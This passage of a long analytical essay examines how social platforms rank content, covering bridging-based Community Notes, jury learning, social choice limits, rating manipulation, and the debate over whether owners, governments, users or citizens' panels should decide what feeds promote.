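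Capping each person's influence does little good if one person can open a thousand accounts, so Tournesol gives more weight to contributors who have an email address from a trusted organisation or whom other trusted contributors vouch for. Tournesol still doesn't limit the influence of a large group of genuine people. If 90 contributors score a video at 1 and 10 score it at −1, the result is 1, whereas Community Notes would treat the same split as a disagreement between camps.

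### Jury learning: choosing whose labels count

Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed a more explicit approach in *Jury Learning* (2022). Classifiers usually learn from the majority label, which hides what smaller groups think. Jury learning instead trains a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new item, based on that person's past labels and the groups they belong to. The designer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws labellers who fit, predicts their judgements and combines them. It repeats this with many juries so that the result doesn't depend on one draw.

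Suppose a town's app rates the usefulness of a post about new kerb ramps. Its model predicts that wheelchair users would give the post 9 out of 10 and other people 4. If 5% of labellers use wheelchairs, the average is 4.25. With a jury of 12 that includes four wheelchair users, the average is 5.67. An editor might defend that jury by arguing that wheelchair users know more about ramps. For a post about the whole town's budget, the same editor might want a jury that mirrors the population.

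In a test of jury learning, practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The designer can also look at the predicted dissent as well as the verdict. But the jurors never see the new item; a model predicts their opinions of it. If the data include few wheelchair users, the model may attribute the opinions of those few to all wheelchair users, which would make a balanced jury look more representative than it is. Jury learning also can't determine which groups deserve seats, though it makes the designer write that choice down.

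### What social choice theory rules out

These methods make different compromises, and social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, explains why some compromise is unavoidable. Suppose three people rank what a shared feed should show:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Local news | Science | Comedy |
| Ben | Science | Comedy | Local news |
| Cara | Comedy | Local news | Science |

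Ana and Cara prefer local news to science, Ana and Ben prefer science to comedy, and Ben and Cara prefer comedy to local news. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever item the feed puts first, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. He set some modest conditions for turning people's rankings into a group ranking:

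- The rule must produce a consistent order, without circles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one item to another, the group ranking must do so too.
- The group's order of two items must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on a third.
- No single person's preferences may always prevail.

With three or more items, no rule can meet all of these conditions.

Arrow's proof concerns rankings, and ratings can carry more information, such as how strongly Ana prefers local news. Averaging ratings never produces a cycle, but it assumes that Ana's 0.8 means the same as Ben's, which nobody can check directly. Rater intercepts in Community Notes and Tournesol's common scale are meant to make that assumption more reasonable. Community Notes also does not meet Arrow's condition about third items, because a note's score depends on its raters' factors, which depend on how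 they rated other notes.

It also breaks a rule most people would expect any vote to follow, that extra support should never hurt. Suppose a note has 20 ratings that average 0.58 after the model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint. With the nine or so extra zeros that Laprevotte describes, its intercept is just over 0.400, enough for publication. If another rater then gives it mild support of 0.20, the intercept falls to 0.394 and the note fails, because the new rating is positive but below the threshold.

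Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. Extra support provably could never revoke the note's publication if other people's past ratings stayed fixed. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) remarks that bridging methods typically lack theoretical guarantees, however well they do in practice. In a replay of X's data, Laprevotte's rule would have published 35,945 more notes, which raters judged about as good as those only X's rule published. Notes that both rules accepted passed Laprevotte's a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

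### Bland posts and unpopular truths

Critics say that bridging rewards content that nobody objects to. Data from Community Notes partly support this, since a note on a scam is about four times as likely to be published as a note on immigration. Words such as "giveaway" and "ethereum" are typical of the published notes with the broadest appeal. A feed that ranked everything by the same scores might mostly show uncontroversial posts.

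Part of the reply is that a high intercept requires active approval, so a note that both sides find pointless scores low. Designers can also rank posts only against others on the same subject, so that posts about immigration, for example, are not ranked against posts about puppies. Diverse Approval did something similar by replacing political posts only with other political posts. Ranking within subjects would keep hard subjects in the feed, but it might still favour the mildest posts on each one, since a vague call for peace can rank above a blunt, accurate account of a massacre.

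A more serious worry is that the minority may be right. If the 10 raters in the minority support a true note and the other 90 reject it, its average is 0.1 and its intercept is 0.5. Bridging therefore gives the minority more weight than averaging does, but it still ranks the true note below one that both camps find acceptable. It also gives 0.5 to a false note that only the majority likes, because it limits each camp's influence whether or not that camp is correct.

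Community Notes may also discourage dissent. Since autumn 2022, contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by rating notes in line with their eventual outcomes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after this change. Among 1,202 people active before and after it, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers interpret this as people learning to go along with the majority.

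Bertani and colleagues report a similar movement towards the centre after the switch to bridging earlier that year, and consider it a success. Partisans may have become fairer, or more careful to give the answers the system rewards. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, and other things changed on the platform in the same period.

Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint. This method predicted new ratings better than X's method. It would no longer penalise raters just for disagreeing with the majority, although a rater can be consistently wrong. To recognise a truth that most raters on both sides reject, a platform needs evidence besides ratings, such as a court record or a measurement.

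### Which division, and who can fake it

Bridging also depends on which division the model detects. Community Notes uses one scale, which mostly runs from left to right. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two scales, its predictions of unseen ratings improved by 6%, but adding a third scale made almost no difference. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. A left-wing and a right-wing sceptic may agree about a vaccine note because both distrust the health agency. A model with one scale treats this as agreement between left and right and misses the disagreement between sceptics and everyone else.

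Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that divided people most. Adding the second scale to the model would not by itself get the unpublished notes published, since their intercepts are low with or without it. A designer would also have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than X's rule, or across either one, which would be looser. In another country, the division that matters might be by religion, language or region.

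Supporters of bridging can reply that the model learns divisions from users' behaviour, so nobody at the company has to pick them. This is an advantage over jury learning if the company is likely to choose groups that suit it. The drawback is that the model can miss a small group's disagreement if its members seldom rate content.

The method also gives people who want to manipulate ratings a reason to impersonate the other side. In the example of the 90 and the 10, suppose note A's supporters create ten accounts that rate like the smaller camp until the model assigns them a factor of −1. They then all rate note A as helpful. The smaller camp's average rises from 0 to 0.5 and the note's intercept from 0.5 to 0.75, while the plain average rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. Each rating from the smaller camp changes the intercept more, so faking those ratings is more effective. Laprevotte also cites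 simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted.

Defences against cheating have drawbacks. X ignores raters whose early ratings too often differ from the outcome, which removes some cheats along with some honest dissenters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's quality as part of the model. Laprevotte's rule publishes a note only if it would still qualify after one more rating of the strongest opposition, which protects against one saboteur but not against many. Tournesol's identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but also exclude people with no trusted organisation to vouch for them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting method with at least three possible results, no dictator and no element of chance will sometimes reward insincere votes, so designers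 can make cheating harder but can't remove every reason for it.

### Truth, fairness or neither

Agreement between opponents can be evidence of truth if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, and the left and the right judge them independently, each approving 80% of the accurate ones. The inaccurate notes favour the left, so the left approves 60% of them and the right 10%. A note that the left approves is 57% likely to be accurate. If the right also approves it, the likelihood rises to 91%.

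The calculation changes if the camps share a mistake. If each approves 60% of the inaccurate notes, a note that both approve is only 64% likely to be accurate. A popular myth about the nation's history, for example, could pass easily. Agreement is also weaker evidence if raters copy one another or guess the result, so the pressure to conform that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe matters for accuracy as well as fairness to minorities.

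On questions of value, agreement between groups is instead a reasonable sign of fairness between them. If religious and secular users both want a programme about caring for elderly parents in the feed, neither group is imposing its standard on the other, though their agreement doesn't prove the programme is good. It is also little evidence of fairness to a third group the model didn't detect, or to people who never rate anything.

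Requiring agreement also favours one side when the two start from different positions. While raters argue about a correction, the false post stays up without it, which benefits whoever wrote the post. Similarly, a feed that required cross-party approval could keep out reports of a real scandal for as long as one party's supporters refused to approve them. A platform can reasonably use bridging to choose among accurate reports, where withholding one leaves room for another, but it has a weaker case for using bridging to decide whether readers learn that a claim is false.

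## Who decides

Somebody has to choose how a platform combines judgements, and some people will reject the result whichever method is used. Knowing what a feed should promote does not determine who has the right to promote it. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but has no right to perform it if the patient refuses. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to anyone who claims power because they know best.

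People can also have the right to decide, which philosophers call legitimacy, and still decide badly. A fairly elected council can close the wrong street. Residents may campaign to reopen it, but most would accept that the decision was the council's to make. A company or a ministry could have excellent judgement about news and still lack legitimacy.

### Authority among people who disagree

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), explained why a free society never settles on one view of the good life. Even people who are willing to live with others on fair terms will disagree about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex, they weigh considerations differently, and their experiences shape their judgement. Rawls called this condition reasonable pluralism, and he did not take it to mean that no view is true. He concluded that, on the most basic political questions, the state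 should act only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept, even if for different reasons. For example, a Catholic may support freedom of worship out of faith, and an atheist may support it out of distrust of churches.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true morality and build it into their systems. He discussed several ways to find such principles. Designers could start from values that already have wide support, such as human rights, ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or beliefs, or combine people's actual opinions by voting and similar methods.

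Someone behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be a football fan, an evangelical Christian or the only reporter on a small newspaper. They would probably reject a rule that let one group's tastes fill everyone's feed, and would want a way to see and refuse what the system was doing. But they could hardly use the exercise to decide whether a reply should have a weight of 1 or 5 in the ranking.

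How far Rawls's standard applies to companies is also debatable. He was writing about states, which can imprison people and are hard for most people to leave. A religious magazine doesn't need atheists' consent to choose its articles, and a small social network is in a similar position. But if a town's shops, clubs and council candidates all reach residents through one app, a resident who leaves it loses much more than a reader who cancels the magazine, so the owner's choices need a better defence.

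### What owners may do

At present, platform owners mostly decide. They set the ranking weights, choose which experiments to launch and can reverse a policy overnight, as Meta did with political content in January 2025. In the United States, they also have considerable legal protection. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, after complaints that the companies were suppressing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that the government may not interfere just to produce a balance of views it prefers.

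This protection may not extend to every feed. The majority said it was not dealing with algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, questioned whether a company expresses anything by using a system that merely predicts what each user will like. A company that demotes posts for failing its own standard of good content may therefore have a stronger constitutional defence than one that only maximises clicks.

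Editorial freedom can also bring liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on the *Moody* decision to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. The law that protects platforms from lawsuits over users' posts therefore did not stop a mother from suing over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended. Another appeals court took the opposite view of Facebook's algorithm in 2025.

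The moral case for letting owners decide is that there can be many of them. If one has poor judgement, users can go elsewhere, and nobody needs official permission to try a different idea of good content. This works well for magazines but less well for social networks, because a user who leaves usually can't take their friends along.

A change of owner can also change the standard for everyone at once. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 because one of them had attracted fewer views than a post by the president. In January 2025 Musk announced that X would promote more informative and entertaining posts, saying that too much negativity was spreading. His stated aim, to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", is sensible and close to what people approve of on reflection. But users had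 no part in choosing it and could not have stopped him from choosing a worse one.

In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, partly because it feared that China's government could influence what Americans watched. A joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture controls moderation and is responsible for retraining the recommender on American users' data. Within days, users accused it of suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration, and California's governor announced an inquiry. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, an explanation that may well be true but that users had no way to check.

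Publishing the code, as X does, makes such checks easier. It does not give users any power to change what they find.

### Britain's plan for trustworthy news

Voters can remove governments, so governments can claim an authority that owners lack. They can also set rules for all large platforms at once, so that no company loses users by being the only one to promote news.

One method is a prominence rule, a legal duty to make designated content easy to find. Britain has long had such a rule for television. The first five channels in the programme guide belong to public service broadcasters, such as the BBC and ITV, and the Media Act 2024 extends the idea to their apps on smart TVs. In June 2026 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on similar rules for social media. Its Green Paper, *Watch this space* (2026), says the government will explore laws to make platforms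 give prominence to news from public service broadcasters, and possibly from national and local publishers.

The government's best evidence concerns the riots that followed the Southport stabbings in summer 2024. Ofcom, the media regulator, noted that algorithmic recommendations played a pivotal role in spreading misleading and divisive stories. Research for DCMS found that local media helped calm tensions by quoting police, religious leaders and community leaders. The government also stresses how many people now depend on feeds. Social media is the main source of news for three-quarters of people aged 16 to 24, according to DCMS's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*.

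A weaker argument for a prominence rule is that people who watch public service news are better informed. They may watch it because they already follow public affairs. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge added reliable news to people's feeds unannounced and found no gain in knowledge, so a prominence rule might affect what appears in people's feeds more than how much they know.

Much of the plan is still undecided. Press Gazette's *News publishers could be made prominent at top of YouTube* reports that Ian Murray, a minister at the department, told journalists the government would first ask platforms to act voluntarily. One example was to place news publishers higher in the results when people search for news. The consultation also asked whether prominence should be permanent or only for crises, and whether users should be able to switch it off. *Defend public service broadcasters*, from the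 National Union of Journalists' London Freelance Branch, answers that prominence should be "always on" and that users should not be able to switch it off.

### Which outlets would qualify

The hardest part is deciding which outlets are trustworthy. Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026), from a media research firm, calls defining quality news "extremely difficult" and designating providers almost as tricky. The main candidates would produce very different lists:

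| Test | Outlets that would pass | Who controls the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public service status | BBC, ITV, STV, Channel 4, 5 and S4C | Parliament |
| "Recognised news publisher" under the Online Safety Act 2023 | Broadcasters, and UK-based publishers with editorial control, a standards code and a complaints process | Parliament, though publishers may run their own complaints process |
| Membership of an approved press regulator | Members of Impress, the only regulator approved so far | The Press Recognition Panel |

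DCMS suggests the second test as a starting point. The Press Recognition Panel objects in *PRP publishes response to the Government's media Green Paper consultation* (2026) that this would treat publishers with independent oversight the same as those that judge complaints against themselves. The panel, which decides whether press regulators are independent enough, therefore wants the third test. But that test would exclude most national newspapers, because they either belong to IPSO, a regulator that has never sought the panel's approval, or handle complaints themselves. It would also make the panel considerably more powerful.

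The News Media Association, which represents many of those newspapers, opposes any official definition. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US issues 'censorship' warning over UK plan to boost 'public service' news* that the association said a definition would mean the state, or a body that answers to the state, was choosing the journalism people see. Its commercial objection is that platforms might comply in the easiest way, by promoting the BBC and ITV, so a broadcaster's version of a story could appear above that of the newspaper that broke it. In InPublishing's *Government's prominence plans risk press freedom, warns News Media Association*, the association concedes that a looser definition would reduce these dangers but might include so many outlets that the rule achieved little.

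A platform has to know roughly where people live to show them the right local paper, and the association doubts that platforms can find this out without intrusive tracking. It would prefer the competition regulator to make platforms share more data and explain their ranking. This would help its members but would not by itself show any more news to a reader who avoids it.

### The American objection

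In September 2026 the US government asked Britain to drop the plan, arguing that for a disfavoured outlet, the effect of boosting government-preferred media is "not meaningfully different than outright removal". Whether this is right depends on what platforms show less of to make room for the promoted news. Suppose news makes up 4% of a feed, split equally between designated outlets and independent journalists. If the platform raises the designated outlets' share of the feed to 10% and shrinks everything else proportionally, the independents lose about 8% of their reach. If it keeps news at 4% of the feed and gives designated outlets nine-tenths of that, the independents' share falls from 2% to 0.4%, an 80% loss that is much closer to removal. A platform that would rather not show news has a reason to choose the second method. A law that required prominence without saying what it should displace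 would leave this choice to the platform.

The Next Web's *The US asked Britain to drop its plan to promote trusted news* reports that the submission also warned that authoritarian governments could copy such a law. The submission asked who would decide which outlets are trustworthy, whether the criteria would be public, whether excluded outlets could appeal, what part outside media literacy groups would play, and what would stop officials' preferences from shaping the rankings. These are good questions regardless of who asks them. Huddleston (2026), a Conservative MP, had already raised the first in June in *Urgent Question in Parliament about the media green paper*, asking whether the decision would rest with an approved list, an algorithm, a regulator or a minister.

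Politicians might use the list against opponents. Westminster Brief's *Media Green Paper* (2026) records a complaint in the House of Lords that a Labour MP had urged the culture secretary to consider "reining in GB News", a right-leaning channel. GB News is a licensed broadcaster, so it would probably pass the test in the Online Safety Act. But a minister with the power to tighten the test could greatly reduce its online audience without closing it or accusing it of breaking any rule.

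The government has promised open criteria, checks and balances, and regard for media freedom and a range of views. An independent body with published reasons and a right of appeal would be safer than a list drawn up by a minister. Giving public service channels prominence on television has not turned them into government mouthpieces, which is some reassurance. But such a list can become fixed. The same six broadcasters have held public service status since 1997, although television has changed greatly since then.

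The consultation closed on 31 August. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Lisa Nandy remained culture secretary. In late September, Taylor (2026), in *Platforms Will Push Back*, still wrote that the government "may" choose compulsion. Platforms can respond to compulsion by blocking the content concerned. After Canada passed a law to make them pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 instead of paying.

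### Approved values and duties without a list

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, apply to far more than news. They require platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting and politically acceptable material. Platforms must display such content prominently, including on home pages and in lists of trending topics. The rules also forbid designs that encourage addiction. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels that a system has attached to them. Services able to influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state.

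Some of these protections would be popular anywhere, but China lacks a way to contest the approved values. A publisher who considers them wrong can't appeal to an independent court, and no opposition party can campaign to change them. The US government fears Britain would encourage this kind of use, though China wrote its rules four years before the Green Paper.

The European Union has mostly avoided specifying what content is good. Under its Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These larger platforms must assess whether their systems endanger elections or public debate, and reduce any serious risk, for instance by changing the recommender. The company chooses the remedy, but the European Commission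 judges whether it is adequate and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. "Public debate" is a vague standard, so the Commission could push companies towards its own view of a healthy feed without publishing a list of what counts as good content.

Offering another feed is of little use if the app doesn't keep the user's choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta made feeds that don't use profiling hard to reach, and switched users back to a profiled feed when they reopened the app. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve the user's choice.

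The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, protects news outlets more narrowly than a prominence rule does. Before a very large platform removes or restricts an outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it usually has to give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. To qualify, outlets declare that they are editorially independent and answer to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation. This too requires a definition of proper journalism, but an outlet that wrongly qualifies gains a short delay before its content is restricted instead of a larger audience.

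### Is newest-first neutral?

Australia is moving in nearly the opposite direction from Britain. Its government published a draft law in early September 2026 under which platforms would have to invite users to turn off algorithmic ranking or risk penalties of more than A$100 million, The Next Web reports. Shortly before the draft was published, a journalist asked the communications minister, Anika Wells, what people would see if they turned ranking off, and she replied that the draft wasn't out yet, according to the Australian Government's *Doorstop Canberra*.

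The usual alternative is a list of posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. This favours accounts that post often, although it looks neutral because nobody judges the posts. If a user follows ten accounts that each post twice a day and one that posts 40 times, the last account fills two-thirds of the feed. If many users had such a feed, publishers would have a good reason to post more often and spend less on each item. In the 2020 election experiments with Meta, people with chronological feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language.

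Newest-first ordering favours people who post often and recently. Its advantage over other rankings is that anyone can check whether a platform is following it, and no executive or official can quietly adjust it to help a political party. It is therefore a good option to guarantee to users who distrust the platform's judgement, though it may give them a worse feed. A prompt is milder than a default because people often leave on a setting they would never choose, as the experiment with hidden like counts showed.

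### A dispute over who may rate the news

A government can also influence feeds through the companies that rate news outlets. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard while investigating possible advertising boycotts. Later that year, it approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on the condition that the new company would not steer advertisers away from outlets because of their politics. After a complaint from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a poor NewsGuard rating, the FTC widened the condition to cover judgements about accuracy and journalistic standards.

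NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for ratings that officials disliked, in breach of the First Amendment. A federal judge had already blocked a similar FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, in August 2025, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC has some grounds for concern, since competing advertisers who secretly agreed to boycott an outlet might break competition law, and a rating that many advertisers use can seriously harm a small publisher. But regulators can investigate agreements between competitors without restricting which ratings an advertising company may use.

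US officials told Britain that the state shouldn't decide which outlets deserve trust. The FTC condition is hard to reconcile with that advice, because restricting the use of private ratings also gives the state influence over the decision. In this case, the restriction benefits outlets with low scores.

### Leaving it to users

If nobody should decide for everyone, each user could choose for themselves. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025. It shows people the topics the system has inferred they like in Reels, the app's short videos, and lets them add or remove topics. Facebook's chatbot controls, launched in October 2026, serve a similar purpose. Bluesky goes further by letting anyone build a feed, and its users can pick from tens of thousands.

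Francis Fukuyama and co-authors proposed in 2021 that other large platforms should open up in this way, letting independent companies provide "middleware", software that ranks or labels posts on the user's behalf. A church, a newspaper or a group of scientists could offer its own version. This suits reasonable pluralism well, because a believer and an atheist could follow different standards without either having to defeat the other.

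The same year, Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law at Stanford, pointed out that it was unclear how the new companies would earn money, or how small firms could afford to assess so many posts in so many languages. She added that users could agree to share their own data with a middleware company, but their feeds also contain private posts from friends who haven't agreed. Platforms can also resist. In 2024 the researcher Ethan Zuckerman asked a court to protect a planned tool that would let Facebook users unfollow everything at once. The judge dismissed the case as premature because the tool didn't exist yet.

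Platform staff estimate that at most a few per cent of people use such controls, so whoever sets the default still decides what most people see. The controls may still be valuable to people who badly need them.

A deeper objection is that individual choices may fail to produce things that people want in common. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, and reading the council's budget report takes each of them £2 worth of effort. Each extra informed resident improves the town's decisions slightly, which is worth 0.1p to each resident. If all 10,000 read the report, each gains £10 for £2 worth of effort. But any one resident who skips it saves £2 and loses only 0.1p. If residents consider only their own gains and losses, they will all skip the report and be worse off than if they had all read it.

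This explains how someone can want an informed public and still remove the budget report from their own feed without contradicting themselves. It also supports collective rules without relying on paternalism. The argument is limited, though, because many people follow politics out of enjoyment or duty, so some of the town will be informed anyway. A rule also can't make residents read the report it puts on their screens.

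### Votes and citizens' panels

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on its policies, and a vote was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In June 2012, about 343,000 people voted on changes to its rules on data and users' rights, and 87% opposed them. Turnout was less than 0.04%, so Facebook made the changes anyway. That December, it asked users whether to abolish the voting system. About 88% of some 669,000 voters opposed this, but a binding vote by then required around 300 million people, and Facebook abolished the system.

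A citizens' panel doesn't need a huge turnout. Organisers choose a small group by lottery, adjust it to resemble the population, and give its members information and time to discuss a question. The members' authority comes from being ordinary people who have thought about the question and have no financial stake in the platform or election to win.

Meta has held several deliberative forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In December 2022 more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 a forum of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered AI chatbots. Majorities in each country thought it acceptable for chatbots to draw on past conversations and behave in human-like ways, provided users knew about it. Meta said the results would inform its work but had not promised to follow them. Neither forum decided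 what a feed should promote.

A company could in principle be bound by a panel's decisions. Meta already accepts rulings on individual posts from its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts and public figures that it set up in 2020, though it treats the board's advice on wider policies as optional. It could similarly commit to following a panel's decisions on how much local news to show.

A panel's recommendation can also go to somebody with a clearer right to decide. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. The government then held a referendum, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. That vote gave the change its authority, on a question the assembly had helped to shape.

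A random panel may not reflect the population. If it has 100 members, a 53–47 vote is weak evidence of what most people think, because chance alone can easily shift the result by ten points in either direction. A group that makes up 2% of the population has a 13% chance of getting no seats. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, but then they have to choose which groups, as a designer does in jury learning. They also choose the question and the experts who brief the panel. A panel asked "How much news should the feed contain?" can't easily answer that the company shouldn't be filling the feed at all.

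### Dividing the decision

Owners, governments, users and panels have different strengths and weaknesses:

| | Accountability | Expertise | Risk of capture | Room for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | To shareholders; users can only leave | Best data and engineers | The owner's politics, or pressure from advertisers and governments | Good if there are real rivals |
| Governments | To voters and courts | Can hire it, but depend on platforms for data | The ruling party or large publishers | Good only with independent courts and appeals |
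| Users | Each answers for their own feed | Know their own wishes, but not the effect on others | Whoever sets the defaults and options | Best of the four |
| Panels | Weak, since members go home afterwards | Acquired from briefings | Whoever sets the question and picks the experts | Good in discussion, poor for those outvoted |

Rating companies would have expertise but little accountability, because the publishers they assess can't vote them out. The lack of accountability matters less if a platform can choose between several raters and each publishes its reasons.

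Several groups can share the decision. In the town with the disputed street closure, national law could require the app to explain its ranking and offer a newest-first feed. A panel of residents could decide that one post in 20 should be local news. An independent body could hear appeals from newspapers that the app had left out, and the company's engineers could predict which of the eligible reports each resident was most likely to read. No group could promote a cause without at least one of the others noticing.

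The harder a choice is for users to notice and avoid, the more authority it needs. A labelled news item that users can turn off needs little more than honesty from the company. A hidden change to everyone's ranking during an election campaign would need much stronger backing, and even a majority vote might not justify it to the people it was meant to influence.

If most residents turned the local news off, the panel would have to decide whether to remove the switch. One reason to remove it is that each person who opts out leaves the others slightly worse off, as in the budget example. But the experiments with added news give little reason to expect that people who had tried to avoid the reports would learn much from them, and without the switch residents would lose their simplest way of telling the panel that it was wrong.
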